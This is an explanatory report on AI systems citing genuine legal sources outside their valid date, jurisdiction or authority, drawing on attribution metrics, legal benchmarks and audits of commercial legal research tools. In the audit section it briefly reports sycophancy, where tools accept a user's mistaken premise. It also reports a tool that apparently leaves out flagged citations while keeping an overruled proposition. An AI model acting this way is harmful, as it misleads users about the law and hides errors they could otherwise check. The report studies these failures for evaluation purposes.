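# Real citations applied at the wrong date, in the wrong place or with the wrong standing in AI-generated answers

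## When is a real source the wrong source for an answer?

Many AI systems attach citations to their answers, such as a link, a section number or the name of a court case, so that readers can check them. Such a citation can mislead even when the document is genuine and the answer reports it correctly. The statute may have since changed, the rule may bind people only in another country, or the finding may come from one early study that later work failed to confirm. This kind of mistake is hard to notice because a reader who follows the link will find the quoted words at the cited location. Scope-faithfulness means using a source only for the date, place, circumstances and strength of claim to which it applies.

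How an answer comes to rely on the wrong source depends partly on where the system gets its material. Parametric memory is what a language model retains from training in its numerical parameters. It covers nothing after the training data end, and developers cannot easily revise it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplements this memory with documents that the system fetches before writing its answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* for a design with two parts. A retriever searched an index of 21 million short passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and a generator wrote the answer from the question and the retrieved passages. They also showed that replacing the index updates such a system without new training.

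Retrieval can prevent outdated answers, but it does not rule them out. An index is only as current as its last update, and it can hold several versions of the same rule. The generator also retains what it learned in training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved documents contained it. So an answer can link to a current document next to a claim that comes from older training data.

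### Three questions about a citation

A citation can fail in three ways: the cited document or provision may not exist (existence), its text may not support what the answer attributes to it (support), or it may not apply to the question with the force the answer gives it (scope). Citation accuracy covers only existence and support. Invented cases, such as those that ChatGPT produced and lawyers filed in the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, fail on existence, whereas a scope error involves a real source that anyone can look up.

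Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should judge legal AI using a formal record of claim, authority and context. In their example, a user has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure sets a 30-day limit, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party. Citing the 30-day rule would be right in a case against a private company, but here it gives the wrong deadline, even though the provision is real and on the right topic.

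Support and scope overlap here. The text of Rule 4(a)(1)(A) supports the statement that the rule sets a 30-day limit, but not the advice that this user has 30 days, so Taranukhin and Shwartz mark the answer as failing on both support and applicability. A checker has to decide which statement to check. If they check the one about the rule, it passes on support, and they will catch the mistake only by asking about scope.

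### A tenant's email

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses the following case in a benchmark of questions on German statutes. On 10 February 2025, a German landlord gives a tenant notice to leave. The tenant cannot find another flat and on 20 February emails the landlord an objection that sets out the hardship the termination would cause. The landlord rejects the objection because it was not a letter with a handwritten signature. The question is whether the email was enough.

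Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the German Civil Code required the tenant to object in writing, normally with a signature by hand. Since 1 January 2025 text form has been enough, which means a legible declaration, on a durable medium, that names the person making it. An email meets that standard, so the landlord is wrong and the tenant's objection is valid in form, although it would not have been a year earlier.

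One line in the Bundesrat's print of the *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act, replaces the German word for "in writing" in section 574b with the words for "in text form". The section number stays the same, so the citation "section 574b" does not show which wording it refers to.

Suppose an AI system tells the tenant that the email was invalid, cites section 574b and quotes the old sentence word for word. The provision exists, the quotation is accurate, and it supports the statement that the objection must be in writing. A reader would find the error only by asking the question about scope, because the old sentence no longer applied to anything a tenant did in February 2025.

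A system could find the old sentence easily, without inventing anything. The law database of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, still offers a version from seven years before the change, WIPO's *Civil Code (as amended up to Act of July 20, 2017), Germany* (2017), under the label "Superseded Text". In May 2024 the English translation on Gesetze im Internet, the German government's website for federal statutes, included amendments only up to August 2021, with a notice that translations may lag behind the German text. Both pages carry a warning. A harder case is a lecture by Siegmund (2025) on the website of the German tenants' association, dated February 2025, the month of the tenant's email. It describes writing as the current requirement and text form as the future one. Siegmund probably wrote it in the last months of 2024, after parliament had adopted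 the change but before it took effect. The date on a page is thus a poor guide to the date of the law it describes, even when a tenant has every reason to trust the publisher.

Because of this mistake, a tenant may believe that a valid email was worthless and drop a good claim. A tenant who made the opposite mistake and relied on the new wording in November 2024 would have sent an email with no legal effect, and might have learned this only after the deadline for objecting. According to the German legal publisher Haufe, a tenant whose landlord has pointed out the right to object must use it at least two months before the notice period ends, or the landlord can refuse to continue the lease for that reason alone.

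### Which version of a rule governs

An answer can cite a legal text after it has been amended or repealed, or before it takes effect, since there is often a delay between a new law's adoption and its entry into force. The Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, adopted the change to section 574b on 26 September 2024. The Federal Law Gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2024), published it on 29 October, but under the Act's general commencement clause it did not come into force until the start of the next quarter, on 1 January 2025. For those two months, the new wording was published but not yet in force. Other parts of the same Act take effect much later. One of them, which turns a permission for social insurance bodies to retrieve certain data into a duty, takes effect on 1 January 2030.

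Case law changes less tidily. A later court with the necessary authority can overrule an earlier decision, which then stops being a reliable statement of the law. Often, though, the later court takes a milder step. It may distinguish the earlier case, in the terminology of *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), by explaining that the facts or legal posture differ, or it may criticize part of the reasoning without necessarily overruling the decision. A distinguished case remains good law for its own kind of facts, and a lawyer who discarded every criticized case would lose many that are still binding.

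Even a cleanly repealed law may still govern a case, because courts usually apply the law that was in force when the relevant events occurred. The reason for this principle, called non-retroactivity, is that people can only follow the rules that exist when they act. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, give the example of a court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016, after a new statutory framework arrived in 2021. The older law would ordinarily govern. But newer provisions may apply to earlier events, for instance to fill a gap in the old law or to protect the parties' rights better. The as-of date of a question, meaning the date whose law or guidance governs it, may therefore be today or many years ago.

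Prior and colleagues give an example in which the current version of a law is the wrong one to apply. On 3 March 2017, a police officer stopped a driver who smelled of alcohol and ordered a blood sample, although a judge was available. At that time, section 81a of the German Code of Criminal Procedure required a judge to order the sample unless delay would endanger the investigation, so the officer's order was unlawful. Since 24 August 2017, a new version has let the police give the order themselves for certain traffic offences. An answer based on the current version would quote it accurately but wrongly conclude that the order was lawful.

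The tenant and the driver illustrate two failures that Prior and colleagues name separately. Post-cutoff staleness means applying a rule that lawmakers replaced after the model's training data ended. Recency bias means preferring the newer version of a rule when an older one governs. The distinction matters for any remedy, because a system that always fetches the latest text would help the tenant but give the driver the wrong rule.

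Two versions of the same section can apply on the same day. The Act that changed section 574b also relaxed the form required for commercial leases themselves, from writing to text form. A transitional provision kept the old requirement for existing leases for another twelve months, unless the parties amended the lease in the meantime. *Die Einführung des Textformerfordernisses in der Gewerberaummiete* (Arnold, 2024) gives 2 January 2026 as the date from which the new rule covers older leases in full. In June 2025, two neighbouring shops could therefore have been subject to different versions of the same section, if one had an unamended lease from 2023 and the other a lease signed that spring.

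An answer makes an error of time when it uses a source that lawmakers or courts have superseded, repealed or overruled, that is not yet in force, or that is newer than the facts it is applied to.

### Place and standing

An answer makes an error of place when it applies a rule outside the territory, court system or authority in which the rule is binding. Taranukhin and Shwartz observe that the claim may still be true somewhere else, which is why it can look so convincing. For example, a lease form from the Queensland Government in Australia carried a warning that it would not be in effect until 1 August 2025. Its date made it the wrong form for a landlord in Brisbane that July, but a landlord in Munich could not use it in any year because it is for a different place. The same error can occur within one country, when a rule belongs to a different state, agency or branch of the courts. Many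 users don't mention a place in their question. When a user asks, without naming a country, how long a tenant has to contest a notice, there is no single answer, and a system that gives one without stating which place it assumed is guessing.

Standing is the weight that a source carries. In law, the main distinction is between binding and persuasive authority. Statutes are binding, and in many systems a higher court's decisions bind the courts below it. A dissenting opinion, a passing remark in a judgment or an agency's list of frequently asked questions does not bind in the same way, even if it describes the law well. Citing one of these as if it settled the point is an error of standing.

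Science has no binding authority in this sense, but its sources differ in weight just as much. A finding may be preliminary, as with a small trial that no one has repeated, or narrow, as with a drug tested only in young adults. The journal may also have retracted the paper, usually leaving it online with a notice that copies elsewhere lack. An answer is wrong to present any of these findings as established. Although a retraction has a date, it fits better under standing than under time, because it removes the finding's weight for questions about any period, while a repealed statute usually still governs events that happened when it was in force.

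Professional bodies and health agencies update medical guidelines as evidence accumulates, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one recommendation at a time, and a superseded edition can stay in circulation for years. A new edition seldom has a start date as exact as a statute's. The as-of date still matters, because whether a doctor acted properly in 2019 normally depends on the guidance available in 2019.

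### Where the error stops

An old source may still be valid. The German Civil Code dates from August 1896, but a tenant cannot tell from its age whether a given section is in force. An answer may also cite a rule that is no longer in force to describe what the law used to be. The sentence "until the end of 2024 the objection had to be in writing" correctly relies on the old text of section 574b, and that text still applies to a tenant who emailed an objection in November 2024.

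Foreign sources and weak ones can also be appropriate. A lawyer may show a court how judges in another country solved a similar problem, provided the brief presents the foreign decision as persuasive rather than binding. Taranukhin and Shwartz allow for this sort of legal argument even when it is likely to lose, provided the answer states current law accurately, marks the proposed extension or change as an argument, and discloses contrary authority. Likewise, an answer may cite a preliminary trial for what it found if it says that the trial was preliminary. In all these cases, whether the source is appropriate depends on how the answer uses it, and cannot be judged from the source's age or origin.

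## Why do citation scores miss the wrong version?

Researchers usually score a citation by comparing the statement in the answer with the passage it cites. The score does not account for the passage's date or legal status. This is reasonable for testing whether the passage supports the statement, as the designers intended, but it means that an answer that relies on a repealed section can earn full marks.

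### Comparing a statement with its source

Much of this work goes back to a definition in the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) framework, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). The definition takes a sentence s that a reader can understand once a time t is fixed, and a source P that the system supplies with it. The pair (s, t) is attributable to P if a generic hearer, reading s relative to t, would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

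Raters need the time t to interpret sentences whose meaning depends on the date. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago," for example, is true or false depending on when someone says it. The definition does not require P to be current at t. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledged this limit, and they left the quality of the source to other measures and avoided judging whether a statement is true. In their studies, five people rated each output, first without the source, to decide whether they understood it, and then with the source beside it. The AIS score is the share of understandable outputs that the majority found fully supported.

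Human rating is slow and expensive, and Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, replaced it with a program. Their benchmark, ALCE, relies on a natural language inference model, which is trained to decide whether one text entails another. Call its output φ(premise, hypothesis), which is 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. For a statement s that cites a set of passages C, the scores are:

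- Citation recall of s = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1; otherwise 0.
- Citation precision of a passage c in C = 1 if s has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0.
- A passage c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other passages in C joined together, s) = 1.

Recall is then averaged over all statements in the answer, and precision over all citations. Low recall points to unsupported statements, and low precision often points to cited passages that do not support the statement and could have been left out.

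Gao and colleagues scored whether answers were correct separately, by comparing them with reference answers. For two of their three sets of questions, the systems searched a copy of Wikipedia from 20 December 2018. A fixed copy makes an experiment repeatable, but it holds only one version of each article, so a system cannot pick the wrong version.

### A superseded section with a perfect score

Suppose three systems are asked about the German tenant who emailed an objection in February 2025, a few weeks after section 574b changed its requirement from written form to text form. Each system answers with one statement and one citation to that section.

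| Statement in the answer | Version of section 574b cited | φ | Recall | Precision | Right for February 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The objection must be in writing | Until the end of 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Text form is enough | From 1 January 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Text form is enough | Until the end of 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The wrong answer gets the same score as the best one. The third system gives the tenant correct advice but links to an old page and scores zero. A reader who wants a supporting source has reason to mark it down, but a tenant would be better off following its advice than following the top-scoring answer in the first row. A repealed section would produce the same result as an amended one, because repeal does not change the words that φ takes as its premise.

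Adding a date to the statement being checked, as in "In February 2025 the objection had to be in writing", would not help much, because a section of a code seldom states when it is valid. A strict reader would fail both the right answer and the wrong one, since neither version of the section entails a claim about February 2025. A more generous reader, who assumes that a statute applies unless there is evidence otherwise, would pass both. The information that distinguishes the versions is usually outside the section, in a commencement clause or in a database label such as WIPO's "Superseded Text".

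The same problem arises with place and standing. A Queensland tenancy rule can entail a sentence about what tenants must do just as a German rule can, and a dissenting opinion entails any sentence that faithfully repeats it.

### What two legal benchmarks compare

Specialists in legal AI have built their own tests. LegalHalBench, by Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, has 1,988 questions on Chinese civil and criminal law. It covers five kinds of error: a wrong name for a law, a wrong section number, an invented provision, a real provision that is irrelevant to the question, and advice that contradicts the rules. Law that was once valid is not among them. Its main measure is the non-hallucinated statute rate:

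Rate = (number of cited statutes whose name, number and content are all correct) / (number of statutes cited)

Two further scores, each from 0 to 10, rate how relevant the statutes are and how truthful the legal claims are.

This rate can expose old wording because the content must match a reference statute. An answer that quoted the former section 574b would fail against a reference containing the new text, but it would fail in the same way as an invented provision. The result would also depend on which version the reference contained. Each record consists of a question, reference statutes and a reference answer, with no separate field for a date. If the events came before an amendment and the reference held today's text, an answer quoting the correct historical wording would count as a hallucination. Invention was the more pressing problem when Hu and colleagues did this work. Even their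 specially trained model reached a rate of only 38%, better than that of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models.

In *CitaLaw*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave AI systems 500 questions from laypeople and 500 from China's legal qualification examination. For statutes, they used a legal language model to check whether the cited article entails the sentence that cites it, the same test as in ALCE. For precedents, they compared the circumstances, illegal acts and decision in the sentence with those in the cited case. Comparing circumstances goes some way towards checking scope, since a precedent with different facts should score lower.

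CitaLaw handles standing more loosely. Its collection of about 500,000 documents includes question-and-answer pairs from the training data of legal chatbots, which Zhang and colleagues classify as precedent cases. A system could therefore cite one of these pairs where a court decision belongs, and the comparison would work the same way. Taranukhin and Shwartz rate both benchmarks as covering place and time only partly, to the extent that the chosen questions and documents happen to determine them.

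### How much of the cited law has changed?

This matters because laws often change. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) examined 156,650 decisions from four courts in Thailand and compared each cited section as it stood on the day of the decision with its text on 1 September 2026. In 79,394 decisions, or 50.7%, lawmakers had since amended or repealed at least one cited section. The share was 67.1% at the Supreme Court, 62.4% at the Constitutional Court, 42.6% at the administrative courts and 23.3% at the appeal court for specialised cases.

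These are shares of decisions, not of citations, so one altered section puts a whole decision in the changed group, even if the only change is a new comma. Of the smaller set of cases that Akarajaradwong and colleagues chose for their benchmark, 71% relied on at least one changed section, although about 65% of the individual citations were still current. The decisions go back as far as 1935, but newer cases are affected too. Half of those from the 2010s had a cited section rewritten within five years. Of the 1,031 Acts that the Thai parliament has passed since 2002, 567 amend or repeal earlier ones.

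A benchmark can go out of date in the same way. The team's earlier test, NitiBench, drew its main set of questions from statutes as they stood in 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations in that set's answer key no longer matched current law, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. An answer that correctly applies the current version of that section could now lose marks.

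The team then checked what 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions record about time. The reference answers in 44 of them cite statutes, at least in part. Only 10 give a date for every item, 9 identify the version of the statute, and 10 record when their statute text was taken. Newer benchmarks identify the version more often (5 of the 14 from 2026, compared with 3 of the 19 from 2024 and 2025).

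Two of the 53 benchmarks audited by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, the German questions of Prior and colleagues and the Chinese ones of Huang and colleagues, were designed to test whether models apply the law of the right date. The audit's conclusion that none of the 53 grades a model on the version is therefore too strong. It fits older and broader tests better, such as the American LegalBench and the Chinese LawBench, neither of which records a version. The audit does not include LegalHalBench or CitaLaw. It lists a jurisdiction for each benchmark but does not check whether individual questions specify one, and it does not cover standing.

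### The same sections in two versions

To measure the effect of using the wrong version of a law, the team built a benchmark of 4,071 questions from 1,670 Thai court cases decided between 1949 and 2026. An AI model extracted the facts and questions, the reference answers were copied from the decisions, and human annotators checked every case against the original ruling. The cited law is unchanged in 487 cases. In 759 cases, lawmakers have amended at least one cited section, and in the other 424, the court relied on at least one provision that is no longer in the statute book.

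Three language models grade each answer on the Thai Bar Council's 0-to-10 scale for examination essays, and the median is the final grade. An answer that reaches the wrong outcome can get at most 4 points. The graders receive the question, the date of the decision, the court's answer and the model's answer.

The experiment used 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and collected three answers per case from each. Every model received the sections that the court had relied on, in one condition as they stood on the date of the decision and in the other as they stood in September 2026. The table shows how many points the models lost on average by reading the current text.

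| Cited law | Cases | Points lost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 487 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| Amended, all cases | 759 | 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| Amended, rule changed | 428 | 0.45 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Amended, wording only | 331 | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 0.70 to 0.88 |

The unchanged cases serve as a control, and the difference there is close to zero, as it should be. The most useful result is the split between cases where the rule changed and cases where only the wording did. Section 1533 of the Civil and Commercial Code once divided marital property between "the man and the woman" and now divides it between the spouses. For a couple with two plots of land, either text gives the same half share. An amendment to section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act also altered little more than a cross-reference, but it changed the rule. The section had protected good-faith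 buyers against the effects of two preceding sections, and the amendment removed that protection for the one that mattered in the case.

A short edit can thus reverse an answer, while a long one can leave it unchanged. Rule changes lowered scores by 0.54 points when the edit was larger than the median and still lowered them by 0.21 when it was smaller. It is unclear who assigned the labels, because the main text says the team did so by hand, but the note to the results table credits the AI judge.

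The 0.79 for repealed law mostly measures the harm from missing law, because a repealed section has no current text and the models received nothing in its place. The 0.45 is a better estimate of the harm from reading a wrong version.

Both losses are modest. Even with the right text, the 13 models averaged only about 3.5 points, so they had plenty of other weaknesses. The version also seldom changed the outcome. On amended law, 59.2% of answers agreed with the court when the models read the text in force, and 57.6% when they read the current one. On repealed law, the shares were 58.4% and 53.9%. Most of the lost points came from weaker reasoning behind the same outcome. But these averages can hide individual cases in which the wrong version flips the answer and gives the people involved the wrong outcome.

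The team also let the models search for the law themselves. When the search covered the law in force on the date of the decision instead of today's law, scores rose by 0.11 on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. The search found the court's sections 48% of the time, up from 40%, but models that rarely searched gained nothing.

### Does Citation F1 fall?

Alongside the examination grade, the team reports Citation F1, which compares the sections a model cites with those the court relied on. If P is the share of the model's cited sections that the court relied on, and R is the share of the court's sections that the model cites, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

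Akarajaradwong and colleagues offer little support for their claim that Citation F1 misses the harm of using the wrong version. On the 428 cases where the rule changed, the grade fell by 0.45 on a scale of 0 to 10, and F1 fell by 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1. These drops are nearly equal as shares of their ranges, at 4.5% and 4%. Over all 1,670 cases, F1 can fall by a larger share of its range than the grade does. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, F1 dropped from 0.778 to 0.645, or 13% of its range, while the grade dropped from 5.11 to 4.60, or 5%. Much of that F1 drop must come from repealed sections, which a model cannot copy from a text that no longer contains them.

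The scorer converts every citation into a section identifier and counts a match when the identifiers agree. It ignores the version, so a citation to the wrong version of the right section always counts as a match, and F1 can fall only when a model cites different sections. When models answer from memory, the scorer also assigns each section they name to the version in force on the date of the decision, so a model that relied on the wrong version gets credit for the right one.

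In one of the benchmark's cases, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, living parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum from Thailand's Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because section 77 quater of the Social Security Act listed the relatives who could receive the money, and siblings were not among them. A year later, a new version of the section took effect, under which full siblings come first when none of the listed relatives exists. The same model answered that the sister could not receive the money when it used the old text, but that she could when it used the current text.

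The court relied on three provisions, including section 77 quater. If both answers cite exactly those three, both score 1 on precision, recall and F1, although one of them awards the sister money that the law then in force denied her. Both also pass the entailment test, since each follows from the version it cites. Only the examination grade can show which answer is right, because the graders have the court's own answer. If their answer key were based on today's law, they would prefer the wrong answer.

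This proves that Citation F1 cannot detect a wrong version as such. It does not show how often the problem arises; the 428 cases are a better guide to that. This limitation also does not apply to every error of scope. A rule from another country has a different identifier, so it would not be on the court's list and precision would fall. Errors of standing are more like wrong versions, because a case name can cover both the binding judgment and a dissent, just as a section number covers both the old text and the new.

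Citation F1 is still useful. In the tests with a search tool, answers with an F1 of at least 0.75 averaged 2.3 points more than answers by the same model that cited none of the court's sections. But citations accounted for only 13% of the differences between a model's answers.

### Invented citations and the strongest models

Invented sources used to be the first concern with legal AI, but the best models now produce almost none. On 13 November 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard compared 33 models on 500 unpublished cases. Answering from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none of them. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Weaker models still invent citations often. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a much smaller open-weight model, invented 53% of its citations in the same test. When the models could search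 the statutes, all 13 proprietary ones had invention rates at or near zero.

With the search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest for its answers, with 7.78 out of 10, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 7.68 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 7.55. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 6.39. Citation F1 ranks the models differently. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came sixth for its answers but had the highest F1, 0.657, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.515. Fable 5.1 found 88% of the sections on the court's list, but it also cited many others, which lowered its precision.

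None of these scores measures whether a leading model would choose the right version on its own. On the leaderboard, the search tool filters statutes by the date of the decision, so the wrong version never appears in the results. The team ran the version swap on 13 open-weight models but not on the proprietary ones. The best of the 13, Muse Glimmer 30B, ranks seventeenth.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues expect the penalty to grow as models improve, because the stronger models in the experiment lost more. Muse Glimmer lost 1.35 points on repealed law, compared with an average of 0.79. They argue that better models base their answers more closely on the text they receive. That is plausible, but the penalty could also shrink. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory alone, higher than any open-weight model scored with the search tool. A model that scores this well from memory might recall the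 older wording, compare it with the date in the question and reject the text it was given.

The narcotics cases offer a small hint, because in 69 of the 74 in the full benchmark, the court relied on law that has since been repealed. With the search tool, Gemini 4 Argon scored 6.39 on narcotics, well below its overall 7.54, even though the tool searched the right law. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.59 on narcotics, close to its overall 7.78. The leaderboard has only about 30 narcotics cases, and they may be hard for other reasons. Running the version swap on the top models would be a much more direct test.

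## What have audits of legal research tools found?

Some legal research tools connect a language model to a legal publisher's database, and publishers have marketed that connection as a solution to invented cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, promised answers "grounded in good law". LexisNexis's promise covers only whether the cited cases exist, while Thomson Reuters's also covers whether they still apply, since overruled cases are not good law.

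Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these promises. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), tested general-purpose models without a legal database on questions about American court cases, such as who wrote an opinion. On average the models hallucinated between 58% and 82% of the time. They made fewer errors about the Supreme Court than about trial courts, and among Supreme Court cases they did worst on the oldest and the newest. These results measure recall of facts about cases, so they do not show how often a model applies a case outside its scope. But a model that has little information about the newest decisions is more likely to present an older one as current.

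### Questions and grades

Magesh and colleagues registered 202 questions on 22 March 2024, before the main tests, so that they could not choose questions based on the results. They pasted each one into three commercial tools. Lexis+ AI searched LexisNexis's cases, statutes and commentary. The other two tools were from Thomson Reuters: Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which searched a similar collection, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they also tested OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered without searching any documents.

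Seventy of the questions depended on a time or a place. Thirty came from issues that the Supreme Court decided between 2000 and 2019, and 19 came from issues on which the federal appeals courts disagree. Eleven were about recent changes in the law, and 10 were about the local rules of particular federal courts.

People with legal training graded every answer by hand, in two steps:

- An answer is *incorrect* if it contains any false statement, even a minor one. If the tool gives no answer or an irrelevant one, the grade is *refusal*.
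- A correct answer is *grounded* if valid references support its main legal claims, *ungrounded* if a main claim has no citation, and *misgrounded* if a cited source does not support the claim or does not apply.

An answer counts as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, as incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded, and as accurate only if it is both correct and grounded. A fourth evaluator independently graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4%.

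The audit catches scope errors because its grading, unlike an entailment test, marks an answer as misgrounded if it accurately reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction. These errors fall under two grades, however. An answer that states overruled law is graded incorrect, while one that states current law but cites an overruled case is graded misgrounded.

### Error rates in 2024

The table shows how many answers contained a hallucination, using the counts in the journal version.

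| Type of question | Questions | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | 16 (20%) | 27 (34%) | 11 (14%) | 34 (43%) |
| Specific to a time or place | 70 | 13 (19%) | 29 (41%) | 18 (26%) | 34 (49%) |
| False premise | 22 | 4 (18%) | 5 (23%) | 1 (5%) | 2 (9%) |
| Facts about a case | 30 | 1 (3%) | 5 (17%) | 4 (13%) | 17 (57%) |
| All | 202 | 34 (17%) | 66 (33%) | 34 (17%) | 87 (43%) |

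Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, Westlaw 42% and Practical Law about 20%. GPT-4 answered 49% accurately without any documents, more than Westlaw, but it also made more errors. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include a false statement.

The updated 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* reports the same main rates as the journal version. The first release, a week earlier, had no results for Westlaw. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary for general readers, gives Westlaw's rate as more than 34%, slightly above the journal's 33%.

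Questions tied to a time or place were harder for three of the four systems, but not for Lexis+ AI. These questions are only a rough guide to the type of error, because a tool can fail one about a 2014 Supreme Court case by misreading the decision, which isn't an error of date, place or standing. The 11 questions on recent changes match errors of date more closely. GPT-4 hallucinated on nine of them, Westlaw on six, and Lexis+ AI and Practical Law on three each. Practical Law gave incomplete answers to another six, so it got only two right. With so few questions, these differences may be due to chance.

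### Overruled law behind a working link

Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) as current law. Under that test, states could not place an undue burden on abortion before a fetus is viable. The US Supreme Court overruled its decision in *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), and an abortion law now needs only a rational basis to survive a challenge under the federal constitution.

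The answer's link led to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. The case had a positive symbol from Shepard's, the LexisNexis service that tracks how later courts treat a decision. The symbol was right about *Reynolds*, but the answer relied on a passage in which *Reynolds* describes *Casey*, so a lawyer who checked the status of the cited case would have found nothing wrong.

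Magesh and colleagues got this answer in a trial before they finalized their list of questions, so their error rates don't include it. Practical Law made the same mistake in the audit itself. All three articles it cited discuss the reversal of *Casey*, and one has "After the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. That answer fails on support as well as scope, and a reader who opened the articles could have caught the mistake.

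The second case concerns car searches in California. In *Arturo D.*, the state's Supreme Court had allowed police to search a car for identity documents without a warrant if the driver failed to produce any. The court overruled that decision in *People v. Lopez* (2019). Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *Lopez* as its authority. A court has to describe an old rule to reject it, so a checker given only that passage of *Lopez* could find support for the answer, while one given the whole opinion would find that *Lopez* contradicts it.

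Lexis+ AI made a similar error with a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land. It presented the law as valid and cited *Byrd v. State*, the decision that struck it down. In another answer, about what an employee must prove in a certain kind of retaliation claim, it said the question was unsettled in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. It cited the most recent controlling decision but gave older lower-court rulings the same standing.

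Westlaw's tool had a different weakness. It often repeated propositions from overruled cases without citing them. Westlaw's KeyCite service puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point, and Magesh and colleagues never saw the tool cite a flagged case in their graded sample. In one answer, the tool correctly stated a rule about which disputes a court may decide, then added an exception without a source. The wording matched a 2003 Missouri appeals decision that the state's Supreme Court overruled on that point a year later. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its text first, then added citations and left out the flagged ones. If so, the error stayed in the answer without the citation that could have exposed it. A scope measure based only on citations would miss such an error.

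The correct grade for an answer can also change after an audit. In spring 2024, Practical Law answered that the law could bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Graders marked this as a hallucination because that circuit's appeals court had ruled the federal ban unconstitutional in 2023, as the article cited in the answer explained. The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling and upheld the ban in June 2024, so the same answer would be correct today.

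### What share of the errors concerned scope?

Magesh and colleagues sorted the hallucinations by cause. Naive retrieval means the search missed the most relevant sources, a reasoning error means the tool misread or misapplied what it found, and sycophancy means it accepted a user's mistaken assumption. The cause closest to this report's subject is inapplicable authority, in which a tool cites or discusses a document that does not legally apply to the question. The document may come from the wrong jurisdiction or court, concern the wrong statute, or be an overruled decision.

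The first row below gives the share of each tool's hallucinations that involved inapplicable authority. The other rows combine those shares with the counts of hallucinated and incomplete answers, so their figures are approximate.

| Inapplicable authority | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hallucinated answers | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Number of answers | 13 | 15 | 12 |
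| Share of all 202 questions | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Share of complete answers | 8% | 10% | 16% |

Which tool does worst depends on how the errors are counted. Inapplicable authority made up a larger share of errors at Lexis+ AI than at the other tools, partly because Lexis+ AI made fewer reasoning errors. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of its hallucinations, compared with 61% of Westlaw's. The three tools cited inapplicable authority on nearly the same share of all questions. Among complete answers, Practical Law had the highest rate, but it gave only 74 of them. The last row matters most to a lawyer deciding whether to trust an answer on the screen.

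Even these figures do not measure the rate of scope errors. The category includes mistakes of topic, as when Lexis+ AI was asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule and described a case about deadlines in the tax court. It can also leave out scope errors. If a tool retrieves a passage saying that *Casey* was overruled and still reports the old test, that may count as a reasoning error instead. The causes can overlap, and the graders had to infer them because the tools listed the documents they had retrieved but did not show which passages the model received.

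Graders counted any answer in which they noticed a scope error as a hallucination, so a single hallucination rate sets an upper limit on how often such errors occurred. For Lexis+ AI, noticed scope errors can have affected at most 17% of answers to these questions. The rate doesn't show how far below that limit the true figure is, or how the errors divide between time, place and standing. Two tools could both score 17%, one because it relies on overruled cases and the other because it misreads valid ones. The first would need better data on the status of cases, while the second would need a model that interprets cases more accurately.

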